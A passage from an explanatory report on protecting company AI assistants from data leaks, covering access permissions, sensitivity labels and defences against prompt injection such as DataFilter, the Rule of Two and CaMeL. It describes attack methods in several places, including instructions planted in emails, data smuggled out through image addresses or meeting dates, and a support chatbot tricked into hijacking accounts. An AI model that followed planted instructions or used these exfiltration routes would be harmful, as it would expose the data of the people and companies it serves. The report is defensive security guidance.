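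Some systems instead remove sensitive details from the finished answer, a method that *Permit* (2026) mentions alongside filtering documents. This is weaker because the model has already read the salary. A filter that searches for the exact figure would miss an answer saying that Reyes earns slightly more than twice as much as a trainee.

The example also needs permissions for individual rows and fields. If the supplier kept all pay data in one spreadsheet and set permissions by document, the manager would see either everyone's details or nobody's. Row permissions could limit the manager to their own team, and field permissions could show salaries but hide bank accounts. Finer permissions expose less data, but someone has to update them whenever people change teams.

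Search systems often split documents into passages, and every passage must keep the permissions of the document it came from. Testers should therefore search for a sentence from the middle of a restricted file as well as its title. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for governing company AI, recommends logging each decision to allow, deny or redact a passage, with the reason. The administrator could then see from the denials that the colleague had asked for Reyes's salary.

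Even a perfect filter would let the colleague see the pay range for Reyes's grade. Someone can also combine permitted facts to work out a secret, as with the bonus forecast.

### Whose rights the search uses

Unlike Copilot, many assistants search with a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person and can often read everything that any user might need. The company's code then has to filter out the records each user is not allowed to see. If a programmer forgets the filter in one place, the database will return the forbidden records without an error, because the service account is allowed to read them.

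Azure AI Search had a related weakness in two test versions from 2025. A program with a service key could retrieve every document without supplying a user token, which identifies the person logged in. Microsoft changed this in November 2025 so that searches without a user token no longer return protected documents.

An agent can also run with the rights of the employee who built it. Suppose the payroll officer builds an agent to answer questions about holiday pay and shares it with all staff. If the agent uses the payroll officer's login, the warehouse supervisor can use it to look up Reyes's salary, because the permission check will approve the search based on the payroll officer's rights.

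Microsoft lists this among ten common mistakes in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, and notes that some tools use the creator's login by default. Its security researchers also found agents that required no login and agents whose owners had left the company. They recommend running agents with each user's permissions, sharing them only with the groups that need them, and giving every agent a current owner. They do not report how many agents had each of these faults, so a company should check its own agents for them.

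A public bot should be a separate assistant with its own search index, because most of its users have no employee account whose access rights it could apply. The supplier's bot might read only published help pages and the logged-in customer's orders. If staff and the public shared an index, a missing filter could expose board papers. With a separate index, the same mistake would expose help pages that anyone can already read, though the supplier would have to maintain two systems.

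Separation matters even more if a company trains a model on its own documents, because a search filter cannot remove what the model has learned. Bhatt and colleagues would let people use such a model only if they are allowed to read every document in its training data. A model for the whole company could then learn only from documents open to all staff, which might exclude much of the material that would make it useful. A payroll model could learn from payroll files, but only people allowed to read all of those files could use it.

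### Checking identity outside the conversation

A permission check is useless if the requester can choose whose permissions it checks. In May 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to add a new email address to someone else's account. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* reports that the bot sent a code to the new address, accepted it from the attacker and then offered a password reset. The code proved only that the attacker could read mail sent to the new address, not that they owned the account.

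Krebs on Security (2026) reports a real attack in which the hijacked accounts included those of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force. According to Paganini in *Instagram Account Hijacks Expose the Security Risks of AI-Powered Support*, the attackers reportedly acknowledged that multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, largely stopped the method.

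TechInformed describes a similar flaw, since fixed, in ServiceNow's business software. It let an attacker with no login act as an employee through an AI workflow, using only the employee's email address.

The supplier's public bot should identify customers from their website login. The safest version of its order-lookup tool would have no field for a customer's name or number. Ordinary code would fill in the customer from the login, so the model could not request Harlow's orders for anyone not logged in as Harlow, even if it had been tricked. The same applies to internal tools. AWS's *Document-level access controls* describes an Amazon cloud search service that filters results using an email address supplied by the application. The application should take that address from the login, never from the chat.

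### Files that too many people can open

An assistant that searches with the user's own access rights protects data only if those rights are correct. At many companies, they are the result of years of quick decisions. For example, someone shares a folder with all staff to meet a deadline, and nobody changes the setting after the project ends. Security staff call this oversharing.

The EDPB's *Norwegian SA issues administrative fine to the University of Agder* describes a case of overly open file access that lasted more than five years and didn't involve AI. The university had kept documents containing personal data in open Microsoft Teams folders since August 2018. An employee noticed in February 2024, and the Norwegian data protection authority fined the university.

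An assistant makes such files much easier to find. Someone once had to know that the folder existed or come across it by chance, but now a question about pay may be enough. The UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), a report on a three-month trial with 20,000 employees, warned that Copilot's search might reveal that users had access to files they shouldn't. In an Australian government trial, some participants did reach such documents, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI*. One agency's representative blamed the agency's poor management of SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files, rather than Copilot. That seems to be the cause, but Copilot made the consequences worse.

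There is no good figure for how common the problem is. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization* (2025) reports that Copilot accessed almost three million confidential records per organisation in six months. The number comes from Concentric AI, which sells data security, and many of the users may have been entitled to see those records.

Microsoft offers reports that show public links, overly large groups and the number of people who can open each site. Correcting every permission may take months, so a company should probably start with payroll, personnel files and unpublished results. In the meantime, it can use a setting called Restricted Content Discovery to hide whole SharePoint sites from Copilot. The setting does not change who can open the files, so an employee with the link could still read them.

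### Permissions that are out of date

Correcting a permission may not immediately change what an assistant can find. To make searches fast, many systems copy documents into an index along with lists of who may read them. If the original permissions change, the index may still contain the old ones.

If the supplier removes the warehouse supervisor's access to a folder of redundancy plans, SharePoint will block the supervisor from opening them, but the assistant may still quote from them. Azure AI Search's SharePoint indexer, which is still in preview, has this weakness. On its next run, it detects permission changes to a file that has its own permissions, but not to a folder whose files inherit theirs. Microsoft warns that unless an administrator requests a refresh, "the index serves stale ACL data", meaning an outdated access control list of who may read a document.

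The simplest solution is to have the assistant query SharePoint directly, which Microsoft recommends for companies that need SharePoint's full permissions. A company that keeps a separate index should test it by removing a tester's access to a folder, waiting for the next index update, and having the tester ask the assistant about a file in that folder. It should repeat the test after removing the tester from a group, because the index may also hold an old copy of the group's membership list.

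### Confidentiality labels and the 2026 Copilot fault

Permissions determine who may open a document, but a company may want to keep some documents away from the assistant even when the user can read them. The company can give these documents a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", and write a rule that stops the assistant from using anything with that label. The rule is part of data loss prevention (DLP) software, which blocks certain uses of sensitive data. Bertram (2026) points out in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* that a file can have a "Highly Confidential" label while no Copilot rule checks for it.

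In early 2026, a coding error stopped Copilot from applying such rules. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that Copilot Chat used emails labelled confidential in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, although it was supposed to exclude all emails with that label. Customers reported the fault on 21 January, Microsoft described the cause in an advisory on 3 February, and by 10 February it was distributing a fix.

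ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* quotes Microsoft as saying nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. The users had written the affected emails themselves, so the fault was less serious than showing them a stranger's mail, but it still removed a protection companies were relying on. Copilot could have put confidential material into a summary that the user then sent to someone else, and instructions planted in another email might also have been able to use that material.

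A test with one labelled email in each mail folder would have revealed the fault. Testers should also check what the assistant discloses when the rule works. In a test after the fix, Copilot withheld an email about an invented "Project Bunny" but confirmed that it had found an internal reference to the project. If the project were a secret takeover, that answer would reveal too much. Bertram warns that document titles and citations can also leak, and that users can bypass the rule by uploading a file into the prompt.

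Labels do not help with unlabelled files. Microsoft released a tool in 2026 that adds a default label to older files, but Redmond (2026), in *Auto-Label Policy puts Sensitivity Labels on Files at Rest*, reports that each organisation can have only one such policy, covering ten sites. Microsoft also plans to introduce a rule in January 2027 that keeps sensitive but unlabelled files out of answers from Copilot Cowork, its agent for longer tasks, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026).

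A summary can also lose its source's label, because it is a new document and the software has to copy the label across. Since July 2026, files that Microsoft 365 Copilot generates have inherited the highest label among their sources, as Kusenberg (2026) explains in *Copilot Created the Document*. However, Windows Forum's *Copilot Audio Overview Inherits Strictest Purview Label When Saved to OneDrive* (2026) reports that an audio summary gets a label when the user saves it to OneDrive, but not when it stays in a Copilot notebook. A company that builds its own assistant should check that labels carry over to every format in which the assistant can save an answer.

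### Statistics that reveal a hidden group

An assistant that answers questions about average pay does not need access to individual salaries. The database can calculate the average, check that the group is large enough to avoid revealing anyone's pay, and send the model only the result. If the model did the calculation, it would have to receive every salary, and a disguised request could get it to list them.

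A minimum group size would not have protected the six-person design team, and subtracting averages can also reveal a group that the company has deliberately hidden. Suppose the supplier has 100 employees with an average salary of 50,000. It publishes averages for every department except its two-person legal team, and the other 98 employees average 49,200. The legal team's average is then:

(100 × 50,000 − 98 × 49,200) / 2 = 89,200

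Either lawyer can then work out the other's salary. The supplier could prevent this by merging the legal team with a larger department in every report. Hiding a second department would also help, but only if the two hidden departments together were large enough.

### When the planted text has an entitled reader

Permissions do not solve the confused deputy problem. If a payroll officer's assistant reads a malicious job application, the permission check will correctly let it retrieve Reyes's salary and bank account. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore concludes that checking the user's identity before retrieval is not enough. Narrow permissions still limit the damage, since the same text in the warehouse supervisor's mailbox could expose far less data.

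Bhatt and colleagues propose checking the access rights of everyone involved, including the recipient. If the account manager asks for a draft reply to Harlow, the assistant would retrieve only documents that both of them may read, unless the account manager explicitly consents to using others. This would have kept the sales director's lowest price out of the summary of the contract talks, where it appeared without any attack.

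The researchers explain that reviewing the finished draft is weaker because the reviewer can miss disguised data. In their example, an outsider's email asks for a meeting and contains a hidden instruction to look up a project's revenue and suggest a date that matches it. The revenue is $7 million, so the assistant proposes 7 May. The employee sees an ordinary date and approves the reply. Checking the recipient's rights would have kept the revenue from the model, so the model could not have encoded it in the date.

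The proposal has two difficulties. First, Harlow is allowed to read almost none of the supplier's files, so the account manager would have to approve exceptions constantly and might stop reading them carefully. Second, a check on recipients does nothing when there is no recipient, as in EchoLeak, where the victim was not writing to anyone and the attacker was only the sender of a retrieved email. To catch such an attack, the system would have to count the sender of every retrieved message as a participant, which would make most questions about customers' emails impossible to answer fully.

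Microsoft has since added a setting that keeps external emails out of Copilot's retrieval. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) described it in August as a preview that was off by default. An administrator who turns it on should test it before relying on it, because *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working* (Redmond, 2026) found that such rules can take days to take effect. The setting would block planted emails like those in EchoLeak and ReLeak, but not instructions in a shared file. It would also prevent the account manager from using Copilot to look up what Harlow had written.

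## Keeping untrusted text from moving data out

An assistant that looks up what Harlow wrote has to read text that Harlow controls, so the parts supplier needs to prevent instructions in that text from causing a data leak. Developers can train the model to ignore planted instructions, or a company can filter what reaches the model. The supplier can also design the system so that a model that follows planted instructions cannot both read confidential data and send it out, and it can block the routes by which data leaves. Most companies need more than one of these defences because each has known gaps.

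### Training the model to rank instructions

A developer can train a model to give some instructions more authority than others. The operator's system prompt ranks above the user's messages, and text from documents, web pages and tools ranks lowest. The training examples contain conflicts, such as a system prompt that forbids discussing prices and a user who asks for a price, or a search result that contains a command. The model scores well if it follows the higher-ranking instruction and treats the command in the search result as information.

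Ranking helps less when the user tells the assistant to follow a document's instructions. If the account manager asks the assistant to do whatever Harlow's email requests, the model has to infer which requests the account manager meant.

OpenAI tested this kind of training on GPT-5 Mini. The model's score on conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's rose from 0.83 to 0.95. It did as well as before on hard science questions, but its win rate in chat comparisons with an older model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%, so the training seems to have made its ordinary replies slightly worse.

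System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, give more direct results for planted text. In July 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 and three other Claude models on two tests. A benchmark from Gray Swan measured the chance that an attacker finds a working attack within 15 attempts. Anthropic's test used 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each.

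| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | Browser attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Browser attempts that succeeded, with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.93% | 0% |

Sonnet 5 came last of the four on the benchmark but first in the browser test without safeguards. Mythos 5 did well on the benchmark, yet nearly a third of the browser attacks on it worked. A company that chose a model based on only one of these tests could easily choose badly for a different job.

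Auto mode adds two checks outside the model. Probes look for planted instructions in whatever a tool returns, and a classifier blocks dangerous tool calls before they run. An attack has to get past both, and none did in 129 scenarios with Opus 5. By the rule of three, the success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%. Anthropic also designed both the test and the safeguards.

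A low success rate per attempt can hide how many scenarios are vulnerable to repeated attacks. In a coding test with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the scenarios. With the probes on, the number of such scenarios was four.

Resistance has still improved quickly. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt when the model operated a computer through its screen. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, which would match 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios. In July, Opus 5 failed in one of 14 scenarios in the same kind of test.

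OpenAI's models also resist direct (typed) attacks much better than indirect (planted) ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones in OpenAI's August tests. Two other versions, Terra and Luna, failed against slightly fewer indirect attacks, at 3.32% and 2.94%. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the order was reversed and the gaps were much wider, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. Companies can now buy newer models, but even the best one in FrontierBreach failed 2.4% of its runs.

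### Filtering the text before the model reads it

A company that rents a model cannot retrain it, but it can filter what the model reads. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, describe a filter that edits suspicious text instead of rejecting it. If a CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant, DataFilter should delete that instruction and keep the education and work history. It works in three steps:

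1. The software gives the filter, itself a small language model, the user's request and the text from outside.
2. The filter copies out the text, leaving out any instructions that do not belong to the request.
3. The main model receives the request and the cleaned text, but never the original.

The filter needs the user's request as input because many harmless documents contain instructions. An email headed "TODOs for the week" is full of them, and a user who asks for a summary wants them kept. An early version of the filter that worked without the request stopped every attack in AgentDojo, the simulated environment used in the banking test, but it did so by deleting everything that looked like an instruction.

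To train the filter, the researchers took about 19,000 ordinary examples, each with a request and a passage of text. They kept one clean copy of each example and made three attacked copies by inserting a request from another example, using a different trick each time. They put the insertion at the start in 20% of cases, at the end in 20% and at a random point in the rest. They also cut some passages short, because early versions of the filter tended to invent an ending after deleting an attack. Training then minimised this quantity:

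Loss = −log p(clean text | request, received text)

Here p is the probability that the filter assigns to the correct clean text, given the request and the text it received. The loss is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p falls.

The table compares DataFilter with other defences on AgentDojo. The first two columns of figures come from tests with GPT-4o, and the last comes from a separate test in which another language model kept rewriting the attack with full knowledge of the defence.

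| Defence | Success of the best of four fixed attacks | Tasks completed with no attack | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 81.4% | 100% |
| Small classifier that flags attacks | 35.7% | 71.1% | 94% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 21.8% | 82.5% | 95% |
| Choosing the tools before reading any data | 6.9% | 68.0% | Not reported |
| Asking GPT-4.1 to find the attack, then deleting it | 2.5% | 72.2% | 93% |
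| DataFilter | 1.2% | 79.4% | 83% |

DataFilter stopped nearly all fixed attacks and lowered the agent's task completion rate by only two percentage points. Wang and colleagues estimate that, with GPT-5.1 as the main model, it raised the cost of a task by 3.7% and the time by 4.0%.

The results in the last column are much worse. In research so far, adaptive attackers, who keep revising an attack in response to the defence, have beaten the published filters they targeted. Few outsiders would know a company's defences well enough to do this, so 83% is closer to a worst case than a forecast. Some of the attacks that beat DataFilter were disguised as a necessary step in the user's task. The false launch checklist that made agents send out customers' incomes worked the same way, and a filter that keeps task-related instructions would probably let it through.

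DataFilter also handles long user messages poorly, so the developer has to extract a short version of the request for it. It treats whatever the user types as trusted, so it doesn't block disguised requests from employees.

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. If a filter catches 95% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a better than even chance of getting at least one through in 14 attempts.

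### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A company can also assume that the model will sometimes follow a planted instruction, and limit what happens next. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions for theft described at the start: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of them prevents the theft.

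According to Willison, vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the route by which data leaves, but they can do this only for combinations of tools they know about. A company that connects its own tools may, without noticing, combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Sometimes a single tool provides all three. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code and publish changes that outsiders can see.

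Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these abilities:

- **A:** processing untrusted input;
- **B:** access to sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** changing something or communicating externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta's condition C is broader than Willison's third condition because it also covers harmful actions that don't leak data, such as deleting a record.

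For an assistant that handles email, the rule leaves three choices:

| What the company restricts | How it works | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| A: untrusted input | The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with messages from new customers |
| B: private data | The assistant cannot open the real mailbox or other internal files | Answers that depend on contracts or past emails |
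| C: outside communication | The assistant writes only to trusted recipients, or waits for a person to check the draft | Some speed |

The first choice is vulnerable to attacks from trusted senders. The supplier may well trust Harlow, but Harlow would benefit from learning the supplier's lowest price, and a criminal could take over any trusted customer's email account.

A company can also misapply the rule by classifying its assistant wrongly. In EchoLeak, displaying the answer was enough to send data out, because the browser fetched an image. An assistant that only reads email and answers questions on screen can therefore have C, even though it seems to have only A and B. Memory also makes an assistant harder to classify, since a planted note can carry untrusted text from one session into the next.

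Meta allows an agent to change its abilities during a session. For instance, it could research a customer on the web and then lose its outside connection before it opens internal files. The text it read online stays in its input, so restoring the connection afterwards would give the agent untrusted text, internal data and a way to send that data out, all at the same time.

David C recommends an even simpler rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. After reading Harlow's email, the assistant could do only what Harlow is allowed to do. This would stop the email from extracting the contract notes, but the assistant could no longer use them to help the account manager write a reply.

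### CaMeL and one email summary

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, 2025) describes CaMeL, a design meant to keep more of the assistant's usefulness. It uses a planning model and a reading model. The planning model receives the user's request but none of the emails, and writes a short program for the task. The reading model receives the emails but cannot call tools. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may read it.

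Suppose the account manager asks for a summary of this week's emails about Harlow, to go to the sales director. One of those emails contains a planted instruction to send the contract to an outside address. CaMeL would handle the task like this:

1. The planning model writes four steps: search the mailbox, have the reading model summarise the results, look up the director in the staff directory, and send the summary to that address.
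2. The software runs the search and labels each email with the people allowed to read it, here its sender and recipients.
3. The reading model writes the summary. The planted instruction may affect the wording, but it cannot add a step or change the address.
4. Before sending, the software checks the supplier's policy, which might say that the recipient must be allowed to read everything that went into the summary.

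The fourth step is a calculation with sets. If R(e) is the set of people who may read email e, then the people who may read a summary of three emails are those in all three sets:

R(summary) = R(e₁) ∩ R(e₂) ∩ R(e₃)

Suppose the first email was between the account manager, the director and Harlow, and the second was between the account manager and the director. The third, which contains the planted text, came from a stranger to the account manager alone. Only the account manager was on all three emails, so the software stops and asks before it sends the summary to Harlow, the stranger or even the director.

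On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this protection, while an undefended system completed 84%. Using CaMeL also means writing policies for each tool and answering extra questions like the one about the director. The protection is a guarantee rather than a measured rate of resistance. If the policies are right and the software has no mistakes, planted text cannot change the plan or send data where a policy forbids it.

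The design cannot handle some tasks. If the account manager asks the assistant to carry out the action items in a memo, the planning model cannot write the steps because it is not allowed to read the memo. Wang and colleagues say such system-level defences suit a very limited set of tasks and so lose a lot of usefulness. They are promoting a rival method, but their objection is sound for any task in which the next step depends on a document's contents.

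CaMeL also cannot ensure that the summary is accurate. A planted sentence might cause the reading model to write that Harlow has accepted the price, and the software would deliver that false statement to the right person. Data can also leak if the company overlooks a way for it to leave. For example, the reading model could put a figure from one email into an image address suggested by another, and a browser displaying the summary would send the figure out when it loaded the image. The software would have to apply its policies to displaying an answer as well as to sending one.

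### Blocking images, addresses and network access

Restricting how data can leave works even if the model follows the attacker's instructions completely. The simplest restriction is to stop answers from loading images from other sites. Users lose some logos and charts, but the assistant can still show pictures stored in the company's own files. Links need similar treatment, such as showing outside addresses in full as plain text so that users at least have to copy them deliberately.

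Lists of approved sites are less reliable than they look, because a company approves a site by name but the risk depends on what the site can do. Microsoft's services fetched outside addresses for attackers in EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak, and Salesforce's list included a domain that anyone could buy. SuperAlign describes a demonstration in which Claude Cowork sent private data out through an approved programming interface. Before approving a site, the company should check whether the site can redirect a visitor, fetch another address or store data in an outsider's account. It should keep the list short and review it when domains come up for renewal.

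Meta suggests a stricter rule, under which agents that browse the web can open only addresses returned by trusted sources, never addresses they composed themselves. This would have stopped the attack in which Rovo added tickets and documents to the end of an attacker's web address. The source has to be trustworthy because, if the assistant could open any address it found in an email, an attacker could list ten addresses, one for each digit, and have the assistant open them in the order that spells out a price. Each request would reveal log2(10), or about 3.3 bits, without the assistant composing an address.

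An assistant's programs should run in a sandbox with no network connection, and the files they produce should contain no links that another server will follow later. This also prevents the assistant from downloading current exchange rates or extra software while it works. Companies also have to check that the sandbox is on. Sophos, a security company, notes that OpenClaw runs tool calls in separate containers only if the user chooses this, and that the containers are "not a perfect security boundary", according to OpenClaw's documentation.

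ReLeak showed that a vendor's statement about network access can be wrong. The company should therefore test whether code in the sandbox can reach a server the company owns, and should test images, links and saved files the same way.

### Asking a person to approve

An assistant that writes to customers must be able to send messages outside the company, but the company can require a person to approve each one before it leaves. The approver needs to see the real address, the full text and any attachments, and preferably a list of the files the assistant used. A summary written by the assistant isn't enough, because the planted text may have influenced it too.

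The main drawback is the attention that approvals require. If the assistant asks the account manager to approve 40 messages a day, that is about 9,000 in a working year. One of them might be malicious, and by then the account manager will be used to clicking "approve" after thousands of harmless requests. Security staff call this approval fatigue. According to Meta, one way a design that follows the Rule of Two can still fail is that users confirm a warning blindly.

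The supplier can reduce fatigue by asking only about unusual messages, such as the first one to a new outside address or any that draw on payroll or contract files. Checking only messages to new recipients would miss a leak to Harlow, a familiar recipient that should not see the lowest price. Even a careful reader can miss disguised data, such as a proposed meeting date that stands for a project's revenue.

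Software can make some of these decisions. Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier to do this, and Willison reports that Anthropic made auto mode the default for several plans of Claude Code, its programming agent. A classifier doesn't get tired, but wording that gets an attacker past it may work at every company that uses it. A company could let software handle routine actions and keep human approval for the few that would do serious harm.

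### Whether better models will be enough

Some people expect trained resistance to make most of this unnecessary. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" and was more excited by that resistance than by the model's other scores. The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 might have solved prompt injection in browsers, citing the 129 scenarios without a successful attack. It also noted that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved.

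David C argued the opposite that same month, December 2025. He thinks that training, detection and marking text as data all try to impose a distinction between data and instructions that language models do not have. He believes companies can at best make attacks rarer and less harmful, and the safeguards he trusts most are ordinary rules outside the model. He also fears a repeat of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of websites and most builders had not protected them. It took a decade of leaks to change the builders' habits.

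OpenAI's advice resembles David C's. Penligent summarises OpenAI's March 2026 guidance as designing systems so that an attack does limited damage even when the manipulation succeeds.

The two positions are partly compatible. A flaw that nobody can remove may still be exploited rarely enough to accept, much as companies accept that an employee will occasionally believe a fraudulent phone call. The July results, which came after David C's article, show that attacks can become much rarer within months. This is consistent with his expectation that their likelihood would fall.

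The disagreement matters when a company decides whether it can leave an exit open. Suppose one attempt succeeds 0.2% of the time, which was Opus 5's rate on the Gray Swan benchmark. If an attacker gets planted text in front of 500 employees' assistants and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

This figure is only rough because real attempts are not independent, but a rate that would be excellent for one assistant may be too high for a large company.

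The optimists have a good case for low-risk work, such as summarising public web pages or sorting general enquiries. For payroll and unpublished results, David C's advice is the safer basis for design, because one successful attack can do lasting harm and a rule enforced outside the model does not depend on which model the company uses.

### Where a small company should start

A company with 20 employees and no security engineer will probably buy its assistant and have only a few settings to change. It could work in this order:

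1. Disconnect whatever the assistant does not need. If nobody needs payroll data and outside email in the same conversation, use separate assistants for them. This costs little and removes one part of the trifecta.
2. Correct access to payroll, personnel files, contracts and unpublished results, since permission checks can only enforce the access rights that the company has set.
3. Turn off remote images, automatic page opening and network access for code, then test each setting with a server the company owns. If the vendor offers no such settings, keep outside email away from the assistant's most sensitive data.
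4. Require approval for messages to new outside addresses and for anything that uses sensitive files. Leave routine internal messages alone, so that people still read the requests they get.
5. Choose a model that resists planted instructions in recent tests of similar work, and leave the vendor's safeguards on. This may take only a few minutes and can happen at any stage, but the company should not reopen an exit because of a good score.
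6. Add a filter such as DataFilter only if the company builds its own assistant and can maintain it. A design like CaMeL requires considerably more work, so a small company without a developer would do better to let the assistant draft messages and have employees send them.
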